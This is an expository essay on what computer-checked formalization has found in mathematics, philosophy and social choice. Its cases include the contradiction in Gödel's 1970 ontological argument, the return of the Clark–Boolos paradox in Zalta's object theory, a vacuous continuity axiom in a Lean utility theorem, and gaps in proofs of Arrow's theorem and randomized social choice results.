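Tao's next large project had no existing proof to check. A magma is a set with an operation ◇ that takes any two members and gives a member of the set. The operation does not have to satisfy any rules, but we can ask whether one rule implies another. Commutativity, x ◇ y = y ◇ x, does not imply associativity. If x ◇ y is the average of x and y, the order makes no difference, but (0 ◇ 0) ◇ 4 is 2 while 0 ◇ (0 ◇ 4) is 1.

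The idea came from a July 2023 question on MathOverflow, a website for research mathematicians, about whether any law lies between associativity and the constant law, x ◇ y = z ◇ w, under which the operation always gives the same result. The project, launched in September 2024, extended the question to implications among all 4,694 laws that use the operation at most four times. Each law might imply any of the others, which makes 4,694 × 4,693, or 22,028,942, possible implications. By 14 April 2025 the participants had settled all of them, each with a proof or a refutation in Lean, according to *The Equational Theories Project* (2025).

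Nobody had to consider 22 million problems separately. If one law implies a second, and the second implies a third, then the first implies the third. A single magma can also refute many implications at once. For example, a magma that satisfies 100 of the laws and breaks the other 4,594 refutes 459,400 implications.

The same shortcuts make errors dangerous, because one false implication near the middle of the web would produce many more. Even if every implication were proved independently and only one proof in ten thousand were wrong, there would be about 2,200 mistakes, and nobody would know where they were. No team of referees could have dealt with errors on that scale. Because Lean checked every contribution, the organizers could accept work from strangers and automated provers without judging how reliable they were. Hartnett's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* describes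 this as solving a problem in small chunks and putting them back together with confidence that each is correct.

The organizers chose the question partly because it suited this approach, and they call the project a pilot. The project shows that mathematicians can now work in a new way, but it is weaker evidence that the approach would help with a theory whose questions don't divide into millions of small, similar pieces.

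### Did the software contribute anything?

In the projects on Blakers–Massey, PFR and magmas, people began formalizing while the mathematics was still changing, and some of the people creating it took part. Finster worked on both the Agda proof and the general theorem that grew out of it. Tao led the formalization of his own PFR paper within weeks of finishing it. The odd order theorem, by contrast, was decades old when Gonthier's team began formalizing it.

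A sceptic could reply that people had all the ideas and only used the software to write them down, and there is a good deal of truth in this. Deligne's note-taking and Simpson's counterexample exposed Voevodsky's errors. Mathematicians can do homotopy type theory on paper, and the proof of Blakers–Massey existed before Hou formalized it. Liao didn't need Lean to find a better exponent. Tao's reflections on PFR also support this view. He found that the mathematically interesting parts were fairly easy to formalize and that the "obvious" technical steps took longest. He spent most of his time organizing the blueprint and the volunteers, and wrote only about 5% of the code.

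The objection is strongest against the kernel, which contributed no ideas to any of these projects, and weaker against the formal languages. Hou and colleagues trace their proof to several years of exchanges between type theorists and category theorists. They explain that a standard argument sometimes looks roundabout once it is translated into type theory, which suggests how to simplify it. Michael Shulman calculated a basic property of the circle in type theory, and Licata then found a shorter way to do it. Gouëzel's better bound also depended on how people had arranged the proof for Lean. The sceptic's distinction matters little for the magmas, because nobody could have trusted the answer without automatic checking.

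PFR is also an unusually favourable example. In the discussion of Tao's reflections, Commelin pointed out that Tao got so much help because the project was famous. Buzzard added that a combinatorics paper may be "flying relatively close to the axioms", while a number theory paper can depend on thousands of pages of earlier work. Even PFR needed a lot of background material. Rémy Degenne, one of the main contributors, had written more than 5,000 lines for the project and thought that none of them concerned the main part of the paper. They were all about entropy, which the paper covers in an appendix.

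## What happened when philosophical theories were formalized?

The PFR volunteers had to build a library about entropy, but they could start from an agreed definition. In philosophy, the axioms of a theory are proposals about concepts that other philosophers understand differently or reject. Philosophers also have less evidence that their axioms are consistent. People have calculated with groups for two centuries, and a contradiction in the group axioms would probably have led to conflicting results. Theories about God or abstract objects have no such history of calculation, so someone has to find any contradiction by reasoning from the axioms, and few people may try.

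The first computer results in this area were small. *Computer Science and Metaphysics* (Kirchner, Benzmüller and Zalta, 2019) reports that Oppenheimer and Zalta used an automated prover on their reconstruction of an argument by the eleventh-century theologian Anselm. One of the reconstruction's three premises implied the conclusion by itself. Fitelson and Zalta found an error in a theorem about Plato's Forms, which an earlier paper had left to readers as an exercise. The two larger cases below involved a contradiction.

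### Gödel's ontological argument

An ontological argument tries to prove from concepts alone that God exists. Anselm gave one, and Descartes gave several about a being with all perfections. The review essay *goedel the third degree* explains that Leibniz tried to supply a premise Descartes had left implicit, that one thing could have all perfections. The logician Kurt Gödel admired Leibniz and worked on his own version of the argument for decades.

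In Princeton in spring 1970, Gödel showed Dana Scott some notes on his ontological argument and asked him to keep them confidential. Scott soon presented a slightly modified version in a seminar, and word spread quickly. Benzmüller and Scott (2025) tell this story in *Notes on Gödel's and Scott's variants of the ontological argument* and go through the manuscript Gödel left behind, also dated 1970.

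#### The axioms

Gödel's only undefined term is "positive", which applies to properties. One property necessarily implies another if, in every possible world, everything that has the first also has the second. He gives three definitions:

- A thing is God-like if it has every positive property.
- A property is an essence of a thing if it necessarily implies every property the thing has.
- A thing has necessary existence if, for each of its essences, there is something with that essence in every possible world.

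In words, his axioms are:

1. If two properties are positive, the property of having both is positive. (A footnote extends this to "any number of summands".)
2. Of any property and its negation, exactly one is positive.
3. A positive property is positive in every possible world.
4. Necessary existence is positive.
5. If a positive property necessarily implies another property, the other property is positive too.

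#### The contradiction

The trouble comes from the definition of essence, which doesn't require a thing to have its own essence.

1. Nothing could be different from itself. So "everything that is different from itself is green" is true in every possible world, because there can be no exceptions. The same goes for any other property in place of green, so being different from oneself necessarily implies every property.
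2. By Gödel's definition, being different from oneself is therefore an essence of everything.
3. For a thing to have necessary existence, something would have to be different from itself. So nothing could have necessary existence.
4. Necessary existence is now also a property that nothing could have, so it necessarily implies every property, including being different from oneself. Necessary existence is positive by axiom 4, so by axiom 5 being different from oneself is positive.
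5. Being different from oneself also necessarily implies being identical to oneself, so axiom 5 makes that positive as well. But these two properties are negations of each other, and axiom 2 allows only one of them to be positive.

The derivation doesn't use the definition of "God-like" at all. Since every statement follows from a contradiction, the axioms of the manuscript prove that God exists and also that God does not exist. (The same feature of logic creates spurious counterfactuals, in which an agent that can prove it won't take an action can also prove anything about what the action would lead to.)

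Christoph Benzmüller and Bruno Woltzenlogel Paleo found the contradiction in 2013 with Leo-II, a program that searches for proofs by itself. Leo-II has a rule that substitutes candidate properties into an axiom without any hint that they will help, which Kirchner and colleagues call "blind-guessing". One of the candidates was the property of being different from oneself. The program's refutation was hard to read, and Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo report in *The Inconsistency in Gödel's Ontological Argument* that it took a lot of time to understand and verify.

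The philosopher Robert Adams had nearly found the inconsistency. Benzmüller and Scott point out in a footnote that he had noticed that a property necessarily false of everything would be an essence of everything, and that this had undesirable consequences. He did not say that the axioms were inconsistent.

#### Scott's version

Scott's definition of essence also requires the thing to have the property. Nothing is different from itself, so step 2 fails and the contradiction disappears. Scott added the clause because it seemed natural, without knowing that it prevented a contradiction. Gödel had included it in earlier notes, and nobody knows whether he left it out in 1970 on purpose.

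A set of axioms is consistent if it has a model, meaning a situation in which all the axioms are true. Nitpick, a program that searches for small models, found that Scott's version has a model with one possible world and one individual, who is God-like.

Scott's version is also valid, and its proof is short. Being God-like is positive, which Scott takes as an axiom and Gödel's footnote implies. A positive property can't be impossible to have, because an impossible property implies its own negation. So there is a God-like being in some possible world. Everything God-like has necessary existence, and being God-like is one of its essences, so there is a God-like being in every world that is possible from there. If our world is among these, there is a God-like being here too. Benzmüller and Scott report that the proof needs only this kind of symmetry between worlds, a weaker assumption than S5,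 the modal logic in which people usually state the argument.

Discovering the inconsistency had a limited effect because the argument became known through Scott's seminar, so a consistent version was in circulation from the start. Philosophers can no longer defend the 1970 manuscript as written, but they can make the same argument with Scott's definition.

#### Modal collapse

Scott's version implies that everything true is necessarily true, a result called modal collapse that many philosophers find unacceptable. Suppose it rained in Princeton this morning. Then a God-like being has the property of being such that it rained in Princeton this morning. Being God-like is an essence of that being, so anything God-like in any possible world has all the being's properties, including this one. Every possible world contains a God-like being, so it rained in Princeton this morning in every possible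 world, which means it could not have been otherwise. The same argument works for any truth.

The philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel published this objection in 1987, and the provers only confirmed it. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that one might conclude there is no free will. Benzmüller and Scott think Gödel probably wanted the result.

Others have changed the premises to avoid the collapse. C. Anthony Anderson kept only half of axiom 2, so that a property and its negation can both fail to be positive, and then had to revise the definitions of essence and God-like. Melvin Fitting applied "positive" to fixed sets of things instead of to concepts such as honesty, which apply to different people in different worlds. Checks in Isabelle confirmed that both versions are valid and avoid the collapse. A drawback of Anderson's version is that it allows several God-like beings that differ in properties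 that are neither positive nor negative.

In 2026 Piergiorgio Odifreddi and Thiago Gomes argued that no such change could work without giving up too much. Positive properties form an ultrafilter, which means roughly that they are consistent with one another and that, for every property, either it or its negation is positive. Odifreddi and Gomes claimed that any theory in which God generates this ultrafilter leads to collapse. Benzmüller (2026), in *Demodalising Gödel's God?*, answers with a model that has two worlds and one individual. The positive properties in each world are exactly the properties the individual has there, so it is God-like in both. But a statement can be true in one world and false in the other, so there is no collapse.

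Axiom 3 fails in this model, and Benzmüller shows that this axiom causes the collapse. If positive properties form an ultrafilter in each world, then the property of being such that it rained is positive in exactly the worlds where it rained. Axiom 3 makes any property that is positive in one world positive in every world, so if it rained in one world, it rained in all of them. Isabelle's kernel checked both the model and this argument, and Claude helped with the formalization. Benzmüller concedes that Odifreddi and Gomes would be right if "the ultrafilter" meant a single one shared by all worlds. So they disagree about whether to count axiom 3 as part of the ultrafilter structure.

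### Zalta's abstract objects

Formalization had a larger effect on Edward Zalta's theory of abstract objects. The theory is meant to explain what we are talking about when we mention numbers, possible worlds or fictional characters. Its central idea is that an object can have a property in two ways. Pinkerton, a real detective, *exemplifies* being a detective. Sherlock Holmes only *encodes* being a detective, because the stories describe him that way, and he exemplifies being a fictional character. The main axiom says that for any condition on properties, there is an abstract object that encodes exactly the properties meeting the condition.

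Without restrictions, the axiom leads to the Clark–Boolos paradox, a relative of Russell's paradox about the set of all sets that do not contain themselves. Let K be the property of encoding some property that one does not exemplify. By the axiom, some abstract object *a* encodes K and nothing else.

- If *a* exemplifies K, then it encodes a property it does not exemplify. K is the only property it encodes, so it does not exemplify K.
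- If *a* does not exemplify K, then it encodes a property it does not exemplify, namely K. So it exemplifies K.

Zalta knew about the paradox and blocked it with a rule of grammar. A formula that mentions encoding could not be used to define a property, so nobody could define K.

#### How the paradox came back

Daniel Kirchner built a version of the theory in Isabelle for his master's thesis. One principle of the theory is that a thing exemplifies a defined property exactly when it meets the definition. *Mechanizing Principia Logico-Metaphysica in Functional Type Theory* (Kirchner, Benzmüller and Zalta, 2017) reports that Kirchner could not verify this principle for certain properties whose definitions contained a definite description, a phrase of the form "the so-and-so". When he assumed the principle for them anyway, he could derive a contradiction.

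The grammar rule had a gap. It did not count encoding formulas inside a definite description. So one could take a property G that everything has, and define the property of being an *x* such that

G applies to the thing that is identical to *x* and encodes a property it does not exemplify.

If *x* encodes such a property, the description picks out *x*, and the statement is true because everything has G. Otherwise the description picks out nothing, and the statement is false under the theory. So *x* has the new property exactly when it would have K, and the paradox returns.

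The October 2016 version of *Principia Logico-Metaphysica*, Zalta's online monograph on the theory, allowed this definition. The problem was discovered partly because Isabelle could not reproduce Zalta's rule. In Isabelle's logic any formula can be turned into a term, so Kirchner had to decide what the forbidden definitions would mean instead of banning them.

#### How the theory changed

The first revision of the axioms was modest. Later versions drop the ban and allow any definition of a property, including K, but some definitions fail to name a property. Zalta's theory already handled descriptions such as "the largest number" this way, using a free logic, which allows names that refer to nothing. Extending this treatment to properties also led to a new definition of what it means for a term to refer to something.

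The computer work also changed which formulas express propositions in the theory. Keeping two kinds of formula apart in Isabelle would have required two versions of every logical connective, so Kirchner used a single kind. In the resulting models every formula expressed a proposition, even formulas about encoding, which suggested that the theory could allow the same. Zalta's theorem that a proposition is necessary exactly when it is true in all possible worlds now covers formulas about encoding too.

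The formalization also led to a small new result. Zalta's monograph had said there are at least six different properties. In Kirchner's models, a property either holds or doesn't hold for each basic object in each world. With two objects and two worlds, that makes four yes-or-no choices, so there are 2⁴ = 16 properties. The team then proved this within the theory itself.

Object theory is thus a clear case of redefinition. Kirchner went on to build a custom proving environment for it, which he summarizes in *Computer-Verified Foundations of Metaphysics* (2024). But Zalta was a co-author and was still revising the theory. A theory whose author had died, or one that many people had already built on, would have been harder to change.

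### Any number, including none

The most recent change to a premise concerns Gödel's footnote to axiom 1. Without the footnote, the axioms do not imply that a God-like being is possible. Benzmüller's *Demodalising Gödel's God?* shows this with a model whose individuals are the natural numbers. In that model, the properties of being greater than 0, greater than 1 and so on are all positive. Any two of them are compatible, but no number is greater than every number, so nothing has all the positive properties. Provers had failed to derive the possibility of a God-like being without the footnote, and Nitpick could not find a counterexample because it tries only finite models.

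The usual formal version of the footnote says that, for any set of positive properties, having all of them is positive. Benzmüller (2026), in *Proofs Without Nominals*, observes that this axiom is far too strong because it covers the empty set. Suppose that no God-like being exists in our world. The formal version lets the set vary between worlds, so we can choose one that is empty in worlds without a God-like being and contains only the impossible property in worlds with one. Something has every property in this set exactly when no God-like being exists. The set is empty in our world, so all its members are trivially positive, and the axiom implies that being such that no God-like being exists is positive. But being God-like is also positive, and it implies that a God-like being exists, so being such that one exists is positive too. These two properties are opposites, so this violates axiom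 2, and a God-like being must therefore exist.

This proof settles questions that Benzmüller and Scott had left open, mostly about whether the argument works in a weaker modal logic, but Benzmüller considers it too trivial to convince anyone. He therefore requires the set to contain at least two different properties. The answers to the open questions still hold under this requirement, with proofs checked in both Isabelle and Lean. But in one of the repaired versions of Gödel's argument, the requirement makes a God-like being impossible, and another definition has to be changed to restore the original conclusion. The axioms can therefore prove or refute the possibility of God depending on how one reads a footnote of a few words.

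### What a check cannot settle

Philosophers who reject the ontological argument have mostly objected to its premises. J. MacIntosh argued in 1991 that the premise that a God-like being is possible already amounts to the conclusion that one exists. Benzmüller replies that the two are not equivalent in the weakest modal logic, but only because that logic allows worlds from which nothing is possible. He grants that this does not answer MacIntosh, and that formal methods do not settle whether the premise can be justified independently. Benzmüller and Scott also conclude that it is still controversial whether Gödel's postulates are convincing. In *Symbolic AI and Gödel's Ontological Argument*, Benzmüller leaves further study of the simplified versions that computers helped to find to theologians and philosophers.

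Benzmüller and Scott showed how little Gödel's proof depends on what "positive" means. They rewrote the axioms in terms of negative properties and proved that a being with every negative property necessarily exists. This being has the same properties as Gödel's God-like being because only the label has changed, and a proof assistant can't check which label is right.

The kernel also checks a translation of the argument. Isabelle has no built-in notion of necessity, so Benzmüller's method translates "necessarily" into a statement about all accessible worlds. The translation can express more than the original logic, including the property of being in one particular world, and a proof that uses such a property may not correspond to any proof in the original logic. Benzmüller went through all 427 formal facts from the 2025 paper and found that every statement proved there has a proof that avoids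 such properties.

The objection that validity was never in dispute is largely right about Scott's version but wrong about the manuscript, whose axioms can't all be true, whatever "positive" means. Even for Scott's version, checking can narrow the options. Anyone who believes that it might not have rained this morning has to give up a premise, and Benzmüller's result about axiom 3 shows where to look. But Sobel had already made this dilemma known, working on paper, 26 years before anyone ran Leo-II on the argument.

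### Why young theories have the most to gain

Both contradictions were in the foundations, where they do more harm than a mistake in a single proof. Roby's misquoted isomorphism invalidated one proof of a true theorem, but when the axioms are inconsistent, even a valid proof from them gives no reason to believe its conclusion.

Established theories are unlikely to contain a hidden contradiction, because people know many examples of what they describe. The symmetries of a square, for instance, satisfy the axioms for groups, so those axioms cannot contradict one another. A new axiomatic theory may have no worked example and few readers who would notice a contradiction. Its author can also still change it, as Zalta did. A consistency check takes little work compared with a full formalization, since it needs only the axioms, the definitions and one model.

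People have begun checking other philosophical systems this way. *A Formalization of Austrian Economics. Praxeological Foundations* (2026) states the axioms of praxeology, a theory of human action, in Lean and proves them consistent by constructing a model. *Bennett's Conjecture in Lean 4* (2026) uses models to test whether two propositions in Spinoza's *Ethics* reduce to the principle that everything has a sufficient reason. *Gödel's and Scott's Variants of the Ontological Argument in Lean 4* (2026) derives the contradiction in Gödel's version again in a second proof assistant.

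We cannot infer from two cases how common contradictions are in young theories. Benzmüller worked on both, and a check that finds nothing is less likely to be published. Automatic searches can also miss models. The praxeology axioms require every moment to have a next moment, so they have no finite models, and somebody had to construct an infinite one.

Consistency is also a weak test of a theory. Nitpick's model of Scott's axioms has only one possible world, so everything true in it is trivially necessary. The model shows that the axioms are consistent, but it doesn't reveal that they lead to modal collapse. Detecting the collapse requires looking for a model in which something could have been otherwise and finding that none exists. Someone developing a new theory would therefore learn more by listing the situations it should allow and looking for a model of each.

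## What has formalizing classical decision theory and social choice found?

The axioms of decision theory are as open to dispute as Gödel's, but economists know many examples that satisfy them. The one contradiction described here is in a formalization, not in the textbooks.

### Expected utility

In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave conditions under which an agent's choices can be described by a single number for each outcome. The agent chooses between lotteries, which assign a probability to each outcome. Write p ≿ q if the agent finds lottery p at least as good as q, and p ≻ q if it finds p strictly better. Write αp + (1 − α)r for the lottery that runs p with probability α and otherwise runs r. The axioms are:

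1. Completeness: for any p and q, either p ≿ q or q ≿ p.
2. Transitivity: if p ≿ q and q ≿ r, then p ≿ r.
3. Continuity: if p ≿ q and q ≿ r, then for some α from 0 to 1 the agent is indifferent between q and αp + (1 − α)r.
4. Independence: for any r and any α above 0 and up to 1, p ≿ q exactly when αp + (1 − α)r ≿ αq + (1 − α)r.

By the theorem, an agent satisfies all four axioms exactly when there is a utility function u on outcomes such that p ≿ q if and only if the expected value of u is at least as high under p as under q. The function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit, as with temperature scales.

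The proof assigns each lottery a utility by comparing it with gambles between the best and worst outcomes. Suppose Paris is the best holiday on offer and a remote village is the worst. If the agent is indifferent between Rome and a gamble with a 70% chance of Paris and a 30% chance of the village, then Rome has utility 0.7. Continuity guarantees that such a percentage exists, and independence guarantees that a lottery's utility is the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities.

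#### In Isabelle

Parsert, in *Theory Neumann_Morgenstern_Utility_Theorem*, states independence in the form above. The Isabelle development, published in 2018, proves the theorem for a finite set of outcomes in almost 2,400 lines. Textbooks usually assume all the axioms from the start. The Isabelle version introduces each one where a proof first uses it, and many of the intermediate results need only some of them. The proof also has to treat separately the case where an agent finds the best and worst outcomes equally good, because the percentages are then no longer unique. The formalization confirmed the standard proof without changing any axiom.

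#### In Lean

Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, formalized the theorem in Lean with two changes to the axioms. One splits independence into a rule for strict preference and a rule for indifference, which Li proves equivalent to the usual axiom. The other replaces continuity with this condition:

if p ≿ q, q ≿ r and p ≻ r, then there are α and β strictly between 0 and 1 such that αp + (1 − α)r ≻ q and q ≻ βp + (1 − β)r.

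Li presents the new version as more precise about boundary cases, but it goes wrong when q is p itself, which it allows. The condition then says that some mixture of p and r is strictly better than p, even though r is worse than p. Someone who prefers an apple to an orange would have to prefer some gamble between the two to getting the apple for sure. But Li also proves from independence that mixing p with something worse always gives something worse than p. So only an agent that is indifferent between all lotteries can satisfy the axioms as printed. The usual version of the condition avoids this by requiring p ≻ q and q ≻ r.

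Li's theorem is still true, and Lean correctly accepts a proof of it. But it covers only agents without preferences, for whom a function that gives every outcome the same number is enough. In *Formalizing Arrow's theorem*, Wiedijk describes a similar accident in Isabelle, where somebody had defined a prime as an integer with exactly two divisors. Because negative divisors count, 7 had four (1, 7, −1 and −7). By Wiedijk's account, the lemmas about primes were all true because no integer met the definition.

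The same paper builds its definition of an AI system with aligned preferences on these axioms, so only a system indifferent to everything could meet it. The definition also requires, as a safety condition, that for every lottery with some chance of catastrophe, there is a lottery the system finds at least as good. Every lottery is at least as good as itself, so this condition excludes no system.

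Trying an example would have exposed the faulty axiom, but comparing the Lean code with the English text would not, because the two agree. Li reports checking that preferences based on expected utility satisfy the axioms, but the code presented with this claim covers only independence. The same check for continuity fails for any agent that prefers one outcome to another.

### Arrow's theorem

Social choice theory studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. Majority voting can fail to produce a consistent ranking even with three voters and three alternatives. Suppose one voter ranks the alternatives A > B > C, another B > C > A, and the third C > A > B. Two of the three voters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

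Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that every other method has a serious defect too. He imposed two conditions on a rule that turns individual rankings into a group ranking. The first, unanimity, requires the group to prefer A to B if everyone does. The second, independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires the group's ranking of A against B to depend only on how each person ranks A against B. With at least three alternatives, the only rules that meet both conditions are dictatorships, which follow one fixed person's preferences.

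The philosopher Richard Routley complained in 1979 that the textbook proofs of Arrow's theorem "are, like the original proofs, invalid". Few people noticed. In *Social Choice Theory in HOL*, Nipkow counted three citations of Routley's paper, against more than 5,000 for the book by Arrow that it criticizes.

#### Two alternatives that might be the same

Nipkow (in Isabelle) and Wiedijk (in the older proof assistant Mizar) independently formalized the same short proof by the economist John Geanakoplos. Neither found a real error, but both had to fill the same small gap. One step of the proof takes alternatives a, b and c, where the group ranks a at least as high as b, and b at least as high as c. It then moves c above a in everyone's ranking. This is impossible if a and c are the same alternative, which can happen when the group is tied between a and b.

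The repair uses the assumption that there are at least three alternatives, so there is some d different from both a and b. The group ranks d either at least as high as b or at most as high as b, and in both cases d can replace one of the two copies of a. The repair took Nipkow about 20 lines.

#### An "and" that should have been an "or"

Nipkow originally wanted to formalize another of Geanakoplos's proofs, which looked shorter. Its main lemma is that the group treats all pairs of alternatives alike. If the people who rank a above b in one election are exactly those who rank a′ above b′ in another, then the group ranks a above b in the first election exactly when it ranks a′ above b′ in the second.

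To prove this, we move a′ to just above a, and b′ to just below b, in everyone's ranking in the first election. If the group ranked a above b before, it still does, because nobody's ranking of those two has changed. By unanimity it also ranks a′ above a and b above b′, so it ranks a′ above b′. Each person now ranks a′ against b′ as in the second election, so the group must rank a′ above b′ in that election too.

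The argument fails if a′ is the same alternative as b, because moving b next to a changes how people rank a against b, which had to stay fixed. The 2001 version of the proof did not cover such overlaps, and Nipkow wrote to Geanakoplos about it in July 2002. The 2005 journal version added the case where the two pairs are swapped, so that a′ is b *and* b′ is a. Nipkow concluded that the "and" should have been an "or", because the proof still left out the cases where only one of these holds.

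In a 2007 textbook chapter, Noam Nisan followed the 2005 proof and said that renaming the alternatives would handle the overlaps. When Nipkow asked how, Nisan replied that a swapped pair could not occur. That would be true if both rankings came from the same election, but the lemma is about rankings from two different elections.

Nipkow filled in the missing case by reversing everyone's ranking, which reduces it to cases already proved. The lemma is correct, and only its proof needed repair. Many accounts assume that the number of alternatives is finite, but the Isabelle proof showed that it need not be, as Routley had already pointed out.

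#### Learning what the theorem says

Wiedijk had trouble with the theorem's statement as well as its proof. He first took unanimity to mean that if everyone finds A at least as good as B, then so does the group. On that reading the theorem is false, because a rule that always declares every alternative tied satisfies both conditions without having a dictator. The correct condition is that if everyone strictly prefers A to B, then so does the group.

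The dictator also has less power than the word suggests. In the version that Geanakoplos proves, the group adopts all of the dictator's strict preferences, but it can still prefer one alternative to another when the dictator is indifferent between them.

Mizar has tools for finding which assumptions a proof needs, and Wiedijk used them to see where the proof relies on having at least three alternatives. The proof uses this assumption in three places. One of them needs only two alternatives, and Wiedijk thought a more careful argument could probably avoid the assumption there altogether.

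### Choosing by lottery

The hard-to-repair proof that Eberl mentioned in the exchange with Paulson and colleagues comes from *The impossibility of extending random dictatorship to weak preferences* (Brandl, Brandt and Suksompong, *Economics Letters*, 2016). Eberl's *Verifying Randomised Social Choice* explains what went wrong.

The paper is about voting rules that return a lottery over the alternatives. Random dictatorship chooses the favourite of a randomly picked voter. If no voter's ranking contains ties, it is the only rule that is both efficient and strategyproof. A rule is efficient if no other lottery would be better for someone and at least as good for everyone else. It is strategyproof if no voter can get a better lottery by lying about their ranking. A ranking does not show how strongly a voter feels, so one lottery counts as better than another only if it gives the voter higher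 expected utility under every utility function that fits the ranking.

The rule can choose a worse alternative when a voter has more than one favourite. Suppose Ann likes tea and coffee equally and Bob prefers tea. If the rule picks one of them at random and tosses a coin when that person's favourites tie, coffee wins a quarter of the time, although tea would suit Ann just as well and Bob better. Brandl and colleagues claimed that no way of handling ties keeps both properties in elections with at least four voters and four alternatives, if the rule also treats all voters alike and all alternatives alike.

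#### The step that failed

They first proved the claim for exactly four voters and four alternatives, by deriving a contradiction from 13 possible sets of rankings. Eberl formalized this part without difficulty. The proof then extends the result to larger elections. If a suitable rule existed for five voters, we could turn it into a rule for four by adding a dummy voter who is indifferent between all the alternatives. (To handle extra alternatives, every real voter ranks them last.) The four-voter rule should then have all the required properties, but the first part of the proof showed that no such rule exists.

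Efficiency, strategyproofness and equal treatment carry over from five voters to four, but agreement with random dictatorship does not. The five-voter rule has to agree with random dictatorship only when each of the five voters has a single favourite, and the dummy voter never has one. So the rule can differ greatly from random dictatorship whenever the dummy is present, and the four-voter result no longer applies. The paper had covered this step in a single paragraph because it is usually routine.

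#### Why a stronger theorem was easier to save

The problem could be fixed in two ways. The first was to add an assumption, as Brandl, Brandt and Suksompong (2018) did in *Corrigendum to “The impossibility of extending random dictatorship to weak preferences”*. According to Eberl, they suggested requiring that the rule ignore voters who are indifferent between all the alternatives. This makes the proof work, but the theorem now covers fewer rules.

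The other way was to drop random dictatorship and show that no rule has the remaining properties. These properties all carry over to smaller elections, so the extension step works, and the original theorem follows directly, without the added assumption. But the proof for four voters becomes harder, needing 47 sets of rankings instead of 13, because it can no longer use random dictatorship to fix the probabilities when there are no ties.

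Florian Brandl, Felix Brandt and Christian Geist had found this stronger result by computer. Four voters can rank four alternatives in 31,640,625 ways, far too many to examine together, so they used a program to search for a small selection that led to a contradiction. An automated solver then confirmed the contradiction. No human-readable proof existed, and a bug in the program that prepared the solver's input could have invalidated the result. They asked Eberl for a formal proof. As a warm-up, Eberl formalized the earlier paper and found the error in it.

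Eberl wrote new tools that derived the conditions inside Isabelle, so nobody had to trust the original program. To make the solver's output readable, Eberl guessed the value of a single probability and checked how few conditions the solver needed to prove the guess. If a few were enough, the guess became a lemma, which shortened the rest of the proof. Eberl repeated this until the solver was no longer needed, leaving a long proof that a person can follow on paper.

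The 2016 proof contained an error, and repairing it weakened the theorem, which later turned out to be true as first stated. Formalization exposed the error and produced the first readable proof of the original, stronger theorem. The stronger theorem did not come from the formalization project, but was the reason for starting it.

### Accounting for assumptions

Axiom's system flagged a gap in Robert Aumann's 1976 theorem, which is about two rational people who start with the same probabilities and then learn different things. Their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge if both people know them, both know that both know them, and so on. In that case, the two probabilities must be equal, so the two people cannot agree to disagree about the event's probability.

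The usual proof is short. Let M be the set of all situations compatible with the common knowledge. The first person's information divides M into parts, and in every part that person gives the event the same probability, say q₁. Averaging over the parts shows that the probability of the event given M is also q₁. The same argument for the second person gives q₂. Since both people began with the same probabilities, they must assign the event the same probability given M, so q₁ = q₂.

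Even this argument assumes that people start with the same prior probabilities, that their information divides the possibilities into separate parts, and that each part has nonzero probability, since otherwise the conditional probabilities are undefined. Axiom Math's *Agree to Disagree* contains the Lean files for a paper whose title calls this kind of listing "assumption accounting". The company's AI system, AxiomProver, wrote formal proofs of two versions of the theorem, and people then tidied up the first. The second version replaces common knowledge with beliefs held with probability at least p, which more realistically describes what people know about each other.

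Nikhil Garg's *EconCSLib* (2026) describes an AI-written Lean library for research on economics and computation, which includes similar accounts for whole papers. The library contains complete formalizations of 11 papers and partial ones of three more. Seven of the 11 are by Garg and co-authors, and the other four are classics of the field. For each paper, the AI system writes a report that lists any mistakes, added assumptions and departures from the published proof.

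Garg gives an example of a discrepancy from one of the seven papers, which is about rating systems. The Lean proof of the theorem that one quantity is strictly greater than another needed the extra assumption that certain probabilities of success stay away from 0 and 1, which was implicit in the paper. This repair is minor, like adding the missing conditions in the *Annals* papers. It is useful to anyone who wants to apply the theorem to a product that always succeeds, but it does not change what the paper is about.

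### Has this changed any debate?

Formalization left most of these theorems unchanged, but several of their proofs needed a small repair. None of the projects led people in the field to adopt a new definition. The clearest change is in randomized social choice, where specialists can now state the impossibility without mentioning random dictatorship.

I know of no dispute in decision theory that a formal list of assumptions has altered. The main dispute about expected utility is whether a rational agent must satisfy independence. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. But they also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. This pattern, the Allais paradox, violates independence because the second choice only replaces an 89% chance of $1 million, which both options in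 the first choice share, with an 89% chance of nothing. Defenders of the axiom call the pattern a mistake, and critics call it reasonable caution. Both sides already knew that expected utility requires independence, because von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is an if-and-only-if result.

Writing about Arrow's theorem, Nipkow found social choice well suited to proof assistants but was similarly unsure whether formalizing more of it would bring new insights.

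Formalization might contribute more to the arguments *for* the axioms, but nobody appears to have published a formalization of those arguments. Money-pump arguments, for example, are meant to show that an agent who violates an axiom can be exploited. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If it owns A, it will pay a penny to swap A for C, another to swap C for B, and another to swap B for A, which leaves it with A again and three pennies fewer. Li mentions money pumps as a reason to accept transitivity, but only in the English text, and the Lean code assumes transitivity. Nobody seems to have published a formalization of Leonard Savage's theorem either, which derives an agent's probabilities as well as its utilities from its preferences.

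Philosophers dispute some of the money pump's assumptions. An agent that foresees the whole sequence of swaps might refuse the first one. Arguments from dynamic consistency, which require an agent to carry out its earlier plans, raise the same difficulty. A formal version would have to specify what the agent knows about future offers and how it predicts its own later choices, a question that also arises for agents that reason about their own code. Listing the assumptions could affect this debate because the two sides do not yet agree on what the argument assumes.

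## What does formalization cost now, and what does it still leave to human judgment?

For a long time, the work involved was reason enough not to formalize Savage's theorem or the money-pump arguments. In 2005, Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk estimated that formalizing one page of a mathematics textbook takes about a week. At that rate, one person would need about ten years to formalize a 500-page book.

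In early 2026, about 30,000 Claude agents took a week to formalize Darij Grinberg's graduate textbook on algebraic combinatorics, which is about 500 pages long (Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues, 2026, *Automatic Textbook Formalization*). Mathlib lacked most of this subject, which deals with counting and arranging objects. The agents covered all 340 theorems and definitions that the team had set as targets. The team estimates the cost at around $100,000, or $200 per page, but the logs don't show how much of the input was billed at the discounted rate for rereading. At full price, the bill would have been $430,000.

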